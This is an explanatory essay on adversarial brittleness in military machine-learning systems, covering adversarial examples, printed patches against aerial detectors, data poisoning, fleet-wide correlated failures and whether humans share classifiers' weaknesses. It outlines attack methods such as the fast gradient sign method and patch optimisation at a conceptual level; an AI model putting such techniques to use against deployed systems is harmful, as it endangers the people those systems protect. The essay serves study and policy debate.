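# Adversarial brittleness and how far armed forces can rely on autonomous systems

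## What adversarial brittleness is and the two conclusions drawn from it

Armed forces are adopting machine learning to find vehicles in aerial video, sort intercepted radio traffic and help weapons recognise targets. To build a system that recognises tanks, developers show a neural network many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing rules that describe a tank. Adversarial brittleness is the tendency of such a system to fail on an image that an opponent has designed, or simply chosen, to defeat it, even if it is very accurate on images like those it was trained on. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, and an exploit is a repeatable way of making a particular system fail.

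The best-known cases come from laboratories. Researchers printed a plastic turtle with a pattern on its shell that led an image classifier to label it a rifle. Other researchers added faint coloured noise to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. People still recognise both animals. In war, an enemy with time, money and a motive designs the input, and analysts disagree about what follows. Some conclude that people must stay in control and that armed forces should limit autonomy in critical functions, meaning selecting targets and using force against them. Others reply that enemies have always deceived human observers too, and that redundancy and quick repair limit the damage.

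### How an adversarial example is made

An attacker uses the mathematics of training in reverse. During training, a developer measures the model's error with a loss function, L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label y. The developer calculates how L changes when each weight changes, and shifts the weights so that L falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and calculates how L changes when each pixel of the image x changes. That set of numbers is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. The attacker then shifts the pixels so that L rises. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

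x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values across all pixels. Each pixel contributes very little, but an image has many thousands of them, so a change too faint for a person to see can make the model assign a different label.

An attacker needs a model to calculate a gradient. In a white-box attack, this is the target model itself, with every weight known. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target, so he trains a stand-in for the same task, works out the alteration on the stand-in, and tries it on the target. An attack transfers when it is built against one model and also works on another. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues expect a real enemy to fall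 between the two extremes, for example by knowing the type of network but not its training images.

Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how an enemy can also learn about a target-identification system by sending different kinds of vehicle past it and noting which ones draw a response. With enough trials, he can build his own version of the system. They distinguish this from poisoning, in which the enemy corrupts the training data. For example, he paints red stars on his armoured vehicles in peacetime so that the model learns to identify enemy vehicles by the star, then removes the stars before going to war. Most of the dispute about brittleness concerns evasion, the literature's term for attacks on a system already in operation.

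Changing every pixel requires access to the image file, and an enemy can seldom get into a drone's camera. Zhang and colleagues point out that an enemy who got into the network could do more destructive things than adjust pixels. The attack that matters most in the field is therefore the adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern. The attacker can change the colours inside the patch as much as he likes, but cannot change anything outside it. Woo and Lee (2026) describe a typical method in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. Their optimiser lowers the detector's highest "objectness" score, which is its confidence that some object is present. It also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a distant camera would blur away. As it runs, they rotate, resize and brighten the patch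 at random so that the pattern does not depend on one camera position.

A patch can cause two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to report a real target, as when camouflage works. A false positive is a report of a target that is not there, as when a decoy works. The harm either error does depends on how much control people have. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets and nobody can stop it.

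### RAND's scenario and its flight trial

Zhang and colleagues analyze a near-future scenario in which Blue, the United States, is searching for a valuable asset that belongs to Red. Blue has aerial cameras, intercepted signals and synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night. People can look at only a small share of this material, so AI systems go through it, another program combines their detections, and analysts confirm the positive ones. Red can hide the asset, which is the only tactic the study examined, or put out decoys until the analysts have no time left for real finds.

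The analysts in this scenario check what the machines report. They may recognize a decoy, because the machines report it, but they have nothing to check when a well-hidden asset goes unreported.

For the flight trial, the RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team designed Red's patches against the same models that Blue was using, which gave Red every advantage of knowledge. According to the report, the patches cut detection to nearly zero when inserted digitally into test images. Printed patches were far less effective. At around 100 feet (30 metres) they could still confuse the models, which in one example marked the Jeep as two objects. Above that height the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

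The team's technical paper gives a worse account of the printed patches and also qualifies the digital result. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. They scored the digital patches by their effect on precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that it finds. For a model tuned on aerial photographs of cars, the larger patch cut precision from 0.45 to 0.00 and recall from 0.62 to 0.01. A patch of random pixels of the same size cut them to 0.27 and 0.38, so part of the loss came from covering up the picture. For a model tuned on drone images of a Humvee, precision fell from 0.71 to 0.02 but recall only from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch hid very little and worked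 instead as a decoy, causing many false detections while the model went on finding the Humvee.

The printed patches most likely failed in the desert because they were too small. In the satellite images used to design one patch, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so the 160-pixel-wide pattern would need to be 48 metres across, but the team printed it 4 feet (1.2 metres) wide. When Hartnett and colleagues shrank a digital patch to 89.5 per cent of its size, it stopped working, though they had trained only one of their patches to tolerate changes of size. The same printed sheets did produce false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone. The trial is good evidence that a patch that works digitally may fail when printed, but weaker evidence that no printed patch can work from the air.

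Zhang and colleagues still draw broad conclusions from it. They argue that Red would need patches at least the size of football fields to defeat sensors at realistic distances, which would be too large for moving vehicles. They also argue that even if an attack worked 99 per cent of the time, Blue could identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. That figure holds only if the chance of identifying the vehicle in each frame is independent of the others. Successive frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle, so a sensor that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next.

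Their other reason for calm is that an enemy often has an easier method. In a test on Mandarin recordings, a system that identifies speakers by voice was right 82 per cent of the time. An optimised adversarial attack, borrowed from work on speech transcription, reduced this to 70 per cent. Plain static reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. Cutting the sampling rate by a tenth was enough to do serious damage, and a listener would not notice the change. Sophisticated attacks therefore look less important, but the system looks no sturdier, because an enemy could defeat it here without optimising an attack.

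### Physical trials since then

The RAND results come from Faster R-CNN detectors, which were not state of the art even at the time, and the team trained each model for eight hours at most. Most newer trials are small. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) describes a real-world test on 1:12 scale model cars, photographed from 5 and 10 centimetres away. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that textures someone could actually apply to a vehicle did less harm to the detectors than unconstrained ones.

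The most recent test also used scale models. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours their printer could produce, designed decals within that range, and stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles. In 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated altitudes, the decal never hid the vehicle from the detector. If the true success rate were 13.3 per cent, 21 failures in a row would still happen one time in twenty, so the test can't exclude the 12.1 per cent found in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the result to full-size vehicles outdoors. In their simulations against a model that labels each pixel of an image, the decal's success rate from directly above or nearly so fell from 69.1 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

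They also compared each decal with an unoptimised one of the same size. For the detectors, 50% to 90% of the apparent effect came from putting any object on the vehicle. Attack rates published without this control are hard to interpret.

Results on real cars are hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 100 feet. Woo and Lee report that patches about 1.2 metres by 0.8, fixed to car roofs at two sites and seen from about 40 and 60 metres up (roughly 130 and 200 feet), reduced the confidence of a YOLOv3 detector to between 0.20 and 0.75 of its normal value. Their table of field results cites an earlier trial, by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, so the measurements may be five years old. The patches were about as wide as RAND's, but they were designed at the scale of a car roof, against a detector tuned to see cars from above,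 and with random resizing built in. Lower confidence does not necessarily mean a missed car, because whether the detector still reports the car depends on the threshold the operator has set.

The trials suggest that an attacker who knows an aerial detector well can use a printed pattern to hide a vehicle from it at low altitude. This gets harder as distance increases and as the attacker knows less about the detector. None of the trials used a fielded military system, and none shows how well decoys would work.

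### The restrictive argument

The case for keeping people in control rests on five premises, which its advocates rarely set out in full.

1. An enemy can design or choose inputs that make a machine-learning system misjudge what it observes.
2. The same inputs do not mislead people.
3. A person who approves or supervises the system's actions will notice the error and correct it in time.
4. Without that person, one exploit can defeat every unit that runs the same software.
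5. Keeping the person there costs less than such failures would.

Therefore people must stay in or on the loop, and armed forces should limit autonomy in critical functions.

David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the clearest statement of the second and third premises in IEEE Spectrum. He argues that random-looking attacks might be rare in civilian life, but that armed forces most want autonomous systems in places the enemy controls, where the enemy can best prepare such attacks. The attacks need not be destabilising, because "humans are typically unaffected by these attacks" and a person working with the machine can, he hopes, recognise one and guide the system back. The Modern War Institute article reaches the same conclusion, that "a human must remain in the loop", after going through the ways to attack a target-identification system. One of its examples,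 in which the enemy repaints his tanks from desert to woodland colours because the model has only seen desert ones, fits the second premise poorly. The three writers call evasion the principle behind camouflage, and camouflage works on people too.

Danks concedes a large exception for surveillance systems, which take in more data than people can review. Some process the data on the sensor and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when somebody wants to check it. He applies this even to the intelligence behind decisions about nuclear weapons, where a person may make the final decision but base it on false information. RAND's scenario has the same problem, since its analysts see only positive detections.

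Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, went further in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018). He advised armed forces to avoid machine learning wherever an adversary can influence its input, at least until researchers understand the attacks better and can defend against them. He would keep it out of target selection, fire control and most command and intelligence work, and use it for logistics, repair and defensive cybersecurity. The fourth premise also comes from Eckersley, who noted, in writing about hacking, that whoever can seize one drone may be able to seize all the drones that share its code. His advice depends much less than Danks's on people being good at catching errors, so it would stand even if poor human checking weakened the case for a person in the loop.

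Different kinds of evidence test these premises. The evidence on the second includes experiments that show people the images that fool classifiers, and any camouflage that fools both people and classifiers. *VFACamou* (2026) describes wearable patterns meant to deceive both drone detectors and human observers, on the grounds that ordinary adversarial patterns are too conspicuous to use. Studies of operators who check a machine's output are relevant to the third premise, particularly studies of automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without enough checking. The fourth depends on how many units share a weakness. For the fifth, the relevant facts are that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator and that a person needs seconds to decide.

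### The permissive argument

The reply accepts that machines are brittle and disputes what follows.

1. Enemies deceive people too, so the proper comparison is between a fallible machine and a fallible person.
2. Sensors and models of different design seldom fail on the same input, so one will catch what another misses.
3. A force will soon notice that an enemy has defeated one of its systems.
4. It can then repair or replace the system faster than the enemy can find a new exploit.
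5. The damage done in the meantime is bearable.

Therefore brittleness is a running cost of war, like jamming, and gives no general reason to limit autonomy.

The historical model is electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept inventing radio and radar devices and the other kept finding ways to counter them. Zhang and colleagues take from that contest the importance of quickly recognising that the enemy has defeated a device, withdrawing it and issuing another. They sketch a similar response cycle for AI. They also expect redundancy to help, because a printed patch that fools a camera will not fool a radar. They would still keep people involved. Analysts confirm detections in their scenario, and they want disagreement between models to trigger human review. Proponents of the permissive argument, not RAND, infer from these findings that autonomy needs no special limits.

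Comparisons of human and machine performance against the same deception test the first premise. The second can be tested by measuring how well attacks transfer between models built differently, which RAND did in part with stand-in models and with spare models kept in reserve. Testing the third and fourth requires wartime records of how long it took to notice a failure and to field a remedy. Laboratory work on retraining, such as RAND's test with radar reflectors, also bears on the fourth. In a newer example, *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) retrained aerial car detectors on fewer than 1,000 labelled images, blanking out the background and pasting random patches onto the cars. They report that the gain in robustness held up against printed patches. This shows that a repair can need little data, but not how soon anyone would know that it was needed.

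An enemy also chooses when to attack, and may find an exploit in peacetime and keep it secret for use in war. Such a reserve exploit casts doubt on both the third and fifth premises, because the defender has seen no failure that would reveal the weakness, and every unit that has it may fail before the first repair arrives.

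## Why a weakness shared by a whole force matters more than its error rate

Developers usually report a model's error rate on a set of test images, which is 1 per cent if it misjudges 100 out of 10,000. That figure predicts performance in war only if the enemy presents the same mix of images. An enemy who learns what the 100 failures have in common can present that kind of image every time, and the model may then fail almost every time. A lower error rate may make the enemy's search longer, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will fail once the enemy has found a kind of image that fools it.

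The average also doesn't show whether units fail separately or together. A force that buys a hundred drones will normally load the same model onto all of them, so an image that defeats one drone will probably defeat many of the others.

### The arithmetic of a fleet

Suppose that n drones each fail with probability p. The expected number of failures is np, whether or not one drone's failure makes another's more likely. The variance, which measures how far the number of failures tends to stray from np, does depend on this. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two drones. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the drones always fail or survive together. Each drone contributes p(1−p) to the variance, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs contributes a further r·p(1−p). Adding these up gives:

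variance = np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give an equivalent formula in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* and discuss its use for loans that default together. For 100 drones that each fail with probability 0.1, the expected loss is 10 drones whether or not the failures are correlated. If failures are independent, the variance is 9, so the standard deviation is 3. If r, the correlation between any two drones' failures, is 0.1, the standard deviation is 9.9. If the drones always fail together, it is 30, and the force has a one in ten chance of losing all 100 drones and otherwise loses none.

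| Correlation r | Expected losses | Standard deviation | Chance of losing 30 drones or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | about 1 in 40 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.9 | about 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 1 in 10 |

The variance alone does not determine the chance of a large loss, so the 1-in-20 figure also assumes a beta-binomial distribution, in which all the drones share a failure probability that varies from one battle to the next.

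Buying more drones of the same kind helps very little. If failures are independent, going from 100 drones to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the share lost from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. If the correlation between failures (r) is 0.1, the standard deviation falls only from 9.9 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

Whether failures happen together matters because a campaign usually needs a minimum number of working drones. An offensive that needs 71 will almost certainly go ahead if failures are independent, but will fail one time in ten if they all happen together. If the harm were proportional to the number of drones lost, this wouldn't matter, since the average loss is the same in every row.

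The values of p and r here are only illustrative. Even with identical software, r can be below 1, because drones see a target from different heights and angles, and a printed patch may work from only some of them. When r is close to 1, however, p is roughly the chance that the enemy has a working exploit and uses it, which tests on ordinary images cannot measure.

### How much damage a weapon does before someone stops it

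The formula counts failures but leaves out how much harm each one does. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre (2016) calls this damage potential, which is the damage a failing system could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential depends on the warhead, the speed of attack, the ammunition carried, the area the weapon can reach and how long the correction takes.

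He compares four weapons that attack radars and could all use the same seeker, the part that recognises a target. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dives into a radar that it finds by itself. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles, and only one of them needs a person to approve each target.

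Suppose the seeker mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM can hit a friendly radar only if one happens to be in its narrow field of view, and the crew can then stop firing. A Harpy can search for hours, and the crew may be unable to recall any Harpies already in the air, though each can destroy only one radar. The drone that needs approval may waste one missile before its operator notices, while the drone that doesn't need it could keep attacking friendly radars until it runs out of missiles.

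A flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every identical weapon, so Scharre tells armed forces to add up the damage potential of all the weapons of that type in use at one time. Even if an autonomous weapon fails less often than one under human control, a fleet of them failing together could kill many civilians or friendly troops, or escalate a crisis.

Scharre's main wartime evidence is the Patriot, an American air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, a little over a week later, a US Navy F/A-18. These were two of the system's 11 engagements. People were nominally in control both times. Scharre concedes that they prevented neither loss, but he argues that they stopped the errors from multiplying. A Patriot that nobody could halt might have repeated the first mistake, classifying an aircraft as a missile, whenever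 similar conditions arose. This inference is reasonable but remains a thought experiment, because no such Patriot existed. Crews did keep their systems on standby after the first loss, but this did not prevent the second. An operator responded to a false missile track by bringing a battery to readiness, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

The argument works best for false positives, because a person can halt a weapon that is attacking the wrong things. If camouflage makes a hundred drones overlook an armoured column, there is no attack to halt, and the damage depends on whether the force has another way to find the column.

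### The monoculture argument

Computer-security researchers made a similar argument about office computers long before anyone applied it to drones. One disease can wipe out a monoculture, a single crop grown over a large area. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had created the same danger in computing. They wrote that the Nimda and Slammer worms had spread quickly because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities and infecting a new one took very little guesswork.

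Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy, such as a backup generator, protects against random faults because two generators seldom break down on the same day. It does little against an attack that can reach every copy, so they recommended diversity, which means using more than one kind of system.

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology-policy blog, argues that common products suffer more attacks because they are attractive targets and because infections spread easily between them. The first reason also applies to weapons. Finding an exploit takes an enemy about the same effort whether ten drones or ten thousand share the flaw, so he has more reason to look for one in a large, uniform fleet. A painted pattern, however, does not spread from drone to drone as a worm does.

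Critics of the argument include Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote it. His *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) argues that experts can secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two, and that two systems offer little of the protection that crops get from hundreds of varieties. His *Software Monoculture* adds that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, so a second system also gives attackers new ways in. How well this last objection applies to a fleet depends on the error. Having three drone models doesn't protect friendly troops if one model starts attacking them, but if one model overlooks enemy tanks, the other two may still find them.

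*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) says that the usual view of monoculture "oversimplifies and misleads" and defends a monoculture combined with automated diversity. Microsoft had already moved in that direction when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code, as CIO Insight reported in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). This scrambling makes copies of a program differ in ways that affect an intruder but not the user. It would not help against an adversarial patch, because every copy of the neural network would still classify the image the same way. Drones would need networks that make different mistakes, and researchers have to measure whether differently designed networks do. Changing supplier may not be enough. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) says that 2022 work by Bommasani and others supports the view that separate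 systems built on shared pre-trained components tend to reject the same people.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that uniformity can do harm even without an attack. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a more accurate shared algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm picks from the same ranking as the first, including any mistakes in it, and loses the fresh assessment it would have had if both had used their own judgement. The paper proves that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is always some algorithm more accurate than the firms' own judgement that both would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people on average without it.

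If two drones search the same road in turn using a model that misses 10 per cent of vehicles, and they always miss the same ones, the second drone finds no vehicles that the first missed. Two worse models that each miss 20 per cent would together miss only 4 per cent if their errors were independent, though that is a strong assumption.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against many objections. They argue that a shared hiring algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do, because the number of jobs stays the same. This argument does not apply to weapons, because nothing limits the number of drones that one exploit can defeat. Their discussion of cheating is more relevant. They accept that a single evaluator may be easier to game, but reply that averaging the scores of an ensemble of many algorithms would mean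 that fooling one achieves little. They are unsure whether firms could do this in practice.

### Vulnerability, autonomy and dependence

People who argue about brittle weapons often confuse three properties. Vulnerability is how easily an enemy can make the system fail. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person's approval. Dependence is how much worse off the force would be without the system.

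Scharre's four radar-hunting weapons differ in autonomy but could all have the same seeker, which would leave them vulnerable to the same trick. Requiring a person's approval limits the damage but doesn't make the seeker harder to fool.

A force can also depend heavily on a system that has no autonomy over targets. When eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. A software error, not an enemy, caused the failure, which Scharre reports nearly led to the loss of the aircraft. Each aircraft had a pilot, and a rule requiring human approval of every attack would have made no difference.

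The Patriots in Iraq were vulnerable to error and could fire automatically, but the coalition's success did not depend on them. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the invasion, and Scharre judges that the two shootdowns did not change the course of the war.

A policy that limits the autonomy of models may not reduce how much a force depends on them. In RAND's scenario, an enemy who blinds the models also blinds the analysts, even though the analysts approve every detection.

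### What a fallback needs

A force can reduce its dependence on a system by keeping a fallback, which is another way to do the same job. The fallback has to be available when the main system fails. At the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979, the emergency cooling pumps started as designed, but the water couldn't get through because someone had left a valve closed. A repair tag covered the warning light, and the operators took eight minutes to find the problem. A fallback must also handle the whole workload, which RAND's analysts could not do.

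People must also have practised using it. In 2009, ice disabled the airspeed indicators of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Within 11 seconds they recognised that they had lost the indicators. The aircraft was still flying normally, but they then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames confusing displays and automation that the pilots could not follow. Having a person ready to take over is not enough if that person cannot understand the situation and do the job unaided.

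Finally, the fallback must not be open to the same exploit. Spare drones running the same model are open to it, as Geer and colleagues' point about redundancy implies, and a person who relies on the model's output may be too. In the first Patriot shootdown, the automated classification failed, the radio system that identifies friendly aircraft failed, and the operator approved the shot. The operator's error was probably not independent of the machine's, because Army researchers found that Patriot operators trusted the automation uncritically. Scharre, who cites this finding, describes the three failures as independent.

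An unannounced exercise with the model switched off would show whether a unit has a working fallback and knows how to use it. To find out whether the fallback shares the model's weakness, testers would have to try the same exploit on both.

### The reply that people fail together too

Scharre argues that people, unlike copies of the same software, are diverse enough to make it "extremely unlikely" that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake. Defenders of autonomy can answer that soldiers are less diverse than this suggests. They learn the same doctrine, train in the same exercises and read the same intelligence, so a deception that exploits a shared assumption can mislead many of them at once. The correlation r in the formula is above zero for people too, and even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation for a hundred units.

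Scharre's own evidence supports this reply. The Army's investigation of the Tornado shootdown criticised the culture of the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". If other crews shared that trust, replacing the crew would have done little to prevent the mistake.

But people who share rules and training can still depart from them. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He correctly reported a malfunction instead, because a first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. Another officer with the same training might have followed the rule.

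There is also some experimental evidence that people make less similar choices when rewarded for it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a study by Ballestero, Hosseini and others in which people and large language models played coordination games. When the rewards favoured different choices, the people diverged but the models remained as similar as before. This is weak evidence about weapons, because language models playing games differ greatly from image classifiers on drones. It does suggest that a force could make its human observers' judgements less correlated by rewarding disagreement, though the observers would still need information of their own, beyond what a single shared model has flagged.

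## Whether people are as easily deceived as machine classifiers

People may see through inputs designed to fool a model and still fall for tricks that would not fool a model, so both sides of the dispute can be right. In most of the relevant experiments, researchers design an image to fool neural networks and then show it to people. This tests whether people share the networks' weaknesses, but it reveals little about weaknesses that only people have, which an enemy can also use.

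### Images shown for a fraction of a second

Nobody can calculate a gradient through a human brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer, in which an image altered to fool one system also fools another. They designed each alteration against ten networks at once, since an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer to the networks that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Then 38 people saw the photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random pattern, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog", to classify each one.

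The alteration shifted pixel values by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255. People could see it, but it was generally too weak to change the answer of someone with unlimited time. As a control, the team turned the same alteration upside down, which preserves its strength but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upright version fooled two networks not used to design it between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, while the inverted one changed their answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images.

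People made more mistakes when the alteration was upright than when it was inverted, so it did more than degrade the picture. In another test, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, the team might show people an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and ask them to choose between cat and dog. People chose the class favoured by the alteration more often than chance would predict.

The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to cover the same sessions, reports that errors were between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than with the inverted control. A separate group, given unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, still made slightly more errors on the upright version, 13.5 per cent against 8.9. The researchers accept that the alteration may have covered useful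 parts of the picture.

### Why a biased choice is not a mistaken identity

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the alterations much fainter, between 2 and 16 steps. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named thing. In one experiment, both pictures might show an omelette, one altered to make networks more likely to label it a cat and the other altered towards a different class, and people had to say which looked more like a cat.

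People chose the version of a picture that the networks favoured more often than chance. With the faintest alteration, they did so 52 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that had not been used to design the alterations. When people only had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even with the strongest alteration.

A standard model of perceptual choice shows how both results can hold. Suppose that a viewer's impression of how cat-like a picture is equals a fixed value plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and that the viewer picks the picture with the stronger impression. If the two pictures differ by d, the chance of picking the more cat-like one is:

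P = Φ(d / (σ√2))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 52 per cent corresponds to a d of about 0.07σ, and 85.3 per cent to about 1.5σ. The omelette cancels out of the formula because both pictures contain it, so even a tiny difference between them can decide the choice.

The alteration still has an effect when viewers are asked what the picture shows. If we assume that the impression of an omelette is 4σ stronger than that of a cat, a viewer will call the picture a cat about 2.3 times in 1,000. Adding 0.07σ to the cat's side raises this to about 2.7 times in 1,000. If the picture is so blurred that cat and omelette are equally likely answers, the same alteration raises the share of "cat" answers by about 2 percentage points.

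An analyst deciding whether a shape is a tank is answering the second kind of question. The experiments show that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but not that an enemy could use such faint patterns to make an analyst mistake a tank for a lorry.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested 200 people on 48 "fooling" images, which look like abstract patterns or television static but which a network labels with great confidence. For each image, participants guessed which of two labels a machine had chosen, with the other label drawn at random from the rest of the set. They picked the machine's label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. When participants chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of them matched the machine more often than chance would predict.

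That last figure is the percentage of participants who were counted as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers recalculated it in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). Someone guessing at random would match the machine on about one image in 48, and Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By that method, 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on 10 per cent of images, against 2 per cent by chance, and none of the 335 people in the two versions of this test matched it on half of them.

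How often people agreed with the network also depended on which wrong labels they were offered. One of the images contains a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labels a volcano. With random alternatives, "volcano" may be the only label that suggests anything orange and curved. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" beside it. Across ten such images, agreement fell from 49.8 per cent with random alternatives to 28.5 per cent with competing ones like these, where chance was 25 per cent. The network was more than 99 per cent confident in each of its labels, which it chose from 1,000.

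They also chose images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. When people chose between competing labels, they agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance would predict. An image that fools many networks therefore does not necessarily fool people.

Zhou and Firestone mostly asked participants to guess how a machine would go wrong, which a person can do without making the same mistake. In one version, however, they asked "What is this?" and got similar results. Participants still had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so those who saw only coloured shapes had to name an object anyway.

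### Alterations that do change what people see

The strongest evidence that designed images can fool people comes from research using networks that are hard to fool. In adversarial training, a developer attacks a network while it is learning and trains it to give the right answer anyway. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained this way to design alterations to pictures. They showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories.

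With the largest alterations in the main tests, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the team aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by chance. Alterations of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. The results changed little when viewing times varied from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on the very short exposures that Elsayed and colleagues used.

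Gaziv and colleagues measure the strength of an alteration as the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and their limit was 30 for a picture with 150,528 values. If those values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, this averages about 8 per cent of the full range per value. That is small compared with the difference between two photographs, but the network can concentrate the changes in the parts of the picture that matter, for example by drawing the outline of a dog's face into another animal's fur. An alteration had to be about twice as strong to have the same effect on people as on the networks.

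For an armed force, seeing a dog in such a picture is still an error, even if the picture arguably does contain one, because the analyst needs to know what is on the ground. Camouflage also works by changing what is visible. The more practical limitation is that the team altered every part of a digital image and did not test anyone who could zoom in, wait for another frame or compare sensors.

The result weakens the assumption that people are immune to adversarial attacks. If developers use adversarial training to make military models more robust, the attacks that still fool those models may be more likely to fool the people supervising them.

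Robust networks still make mistakes that people do not. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed. For example, one network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. The four networks in the study matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time.

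The average for the four networks was bound to be about 50 per cent, because whenever a person agreed with one network in a pair, they disagreed with the other. A network that categorised pictures as people do would have done clearly better than its rivals, but none did. Seventeen other robust networks, which the researchers had not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with an individual person 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time.

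Reznik and colleagues caution that they designed the pictures to fool particular networks and could not do the same for a particular person. Each person may have weak spots that nobody has found because nobody can search a person for them in the same way.

### People and vision-language models

The networks in these studies only assign labels. Newer vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, and some analysts hope that their wider knowledge will make them behave more like people. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests them on pictures that contradict common sense. People scored 96 per cent. Three open models, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, scored 35 to 37 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent on ordinary pictures. These are small models from earlier generations, so the gap is weak evidence about the best current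 systems. It suggests that a model can fail when it relies more on learned expectations than on the picture, and an enemy could exploit that by arranging an unlikely scene.

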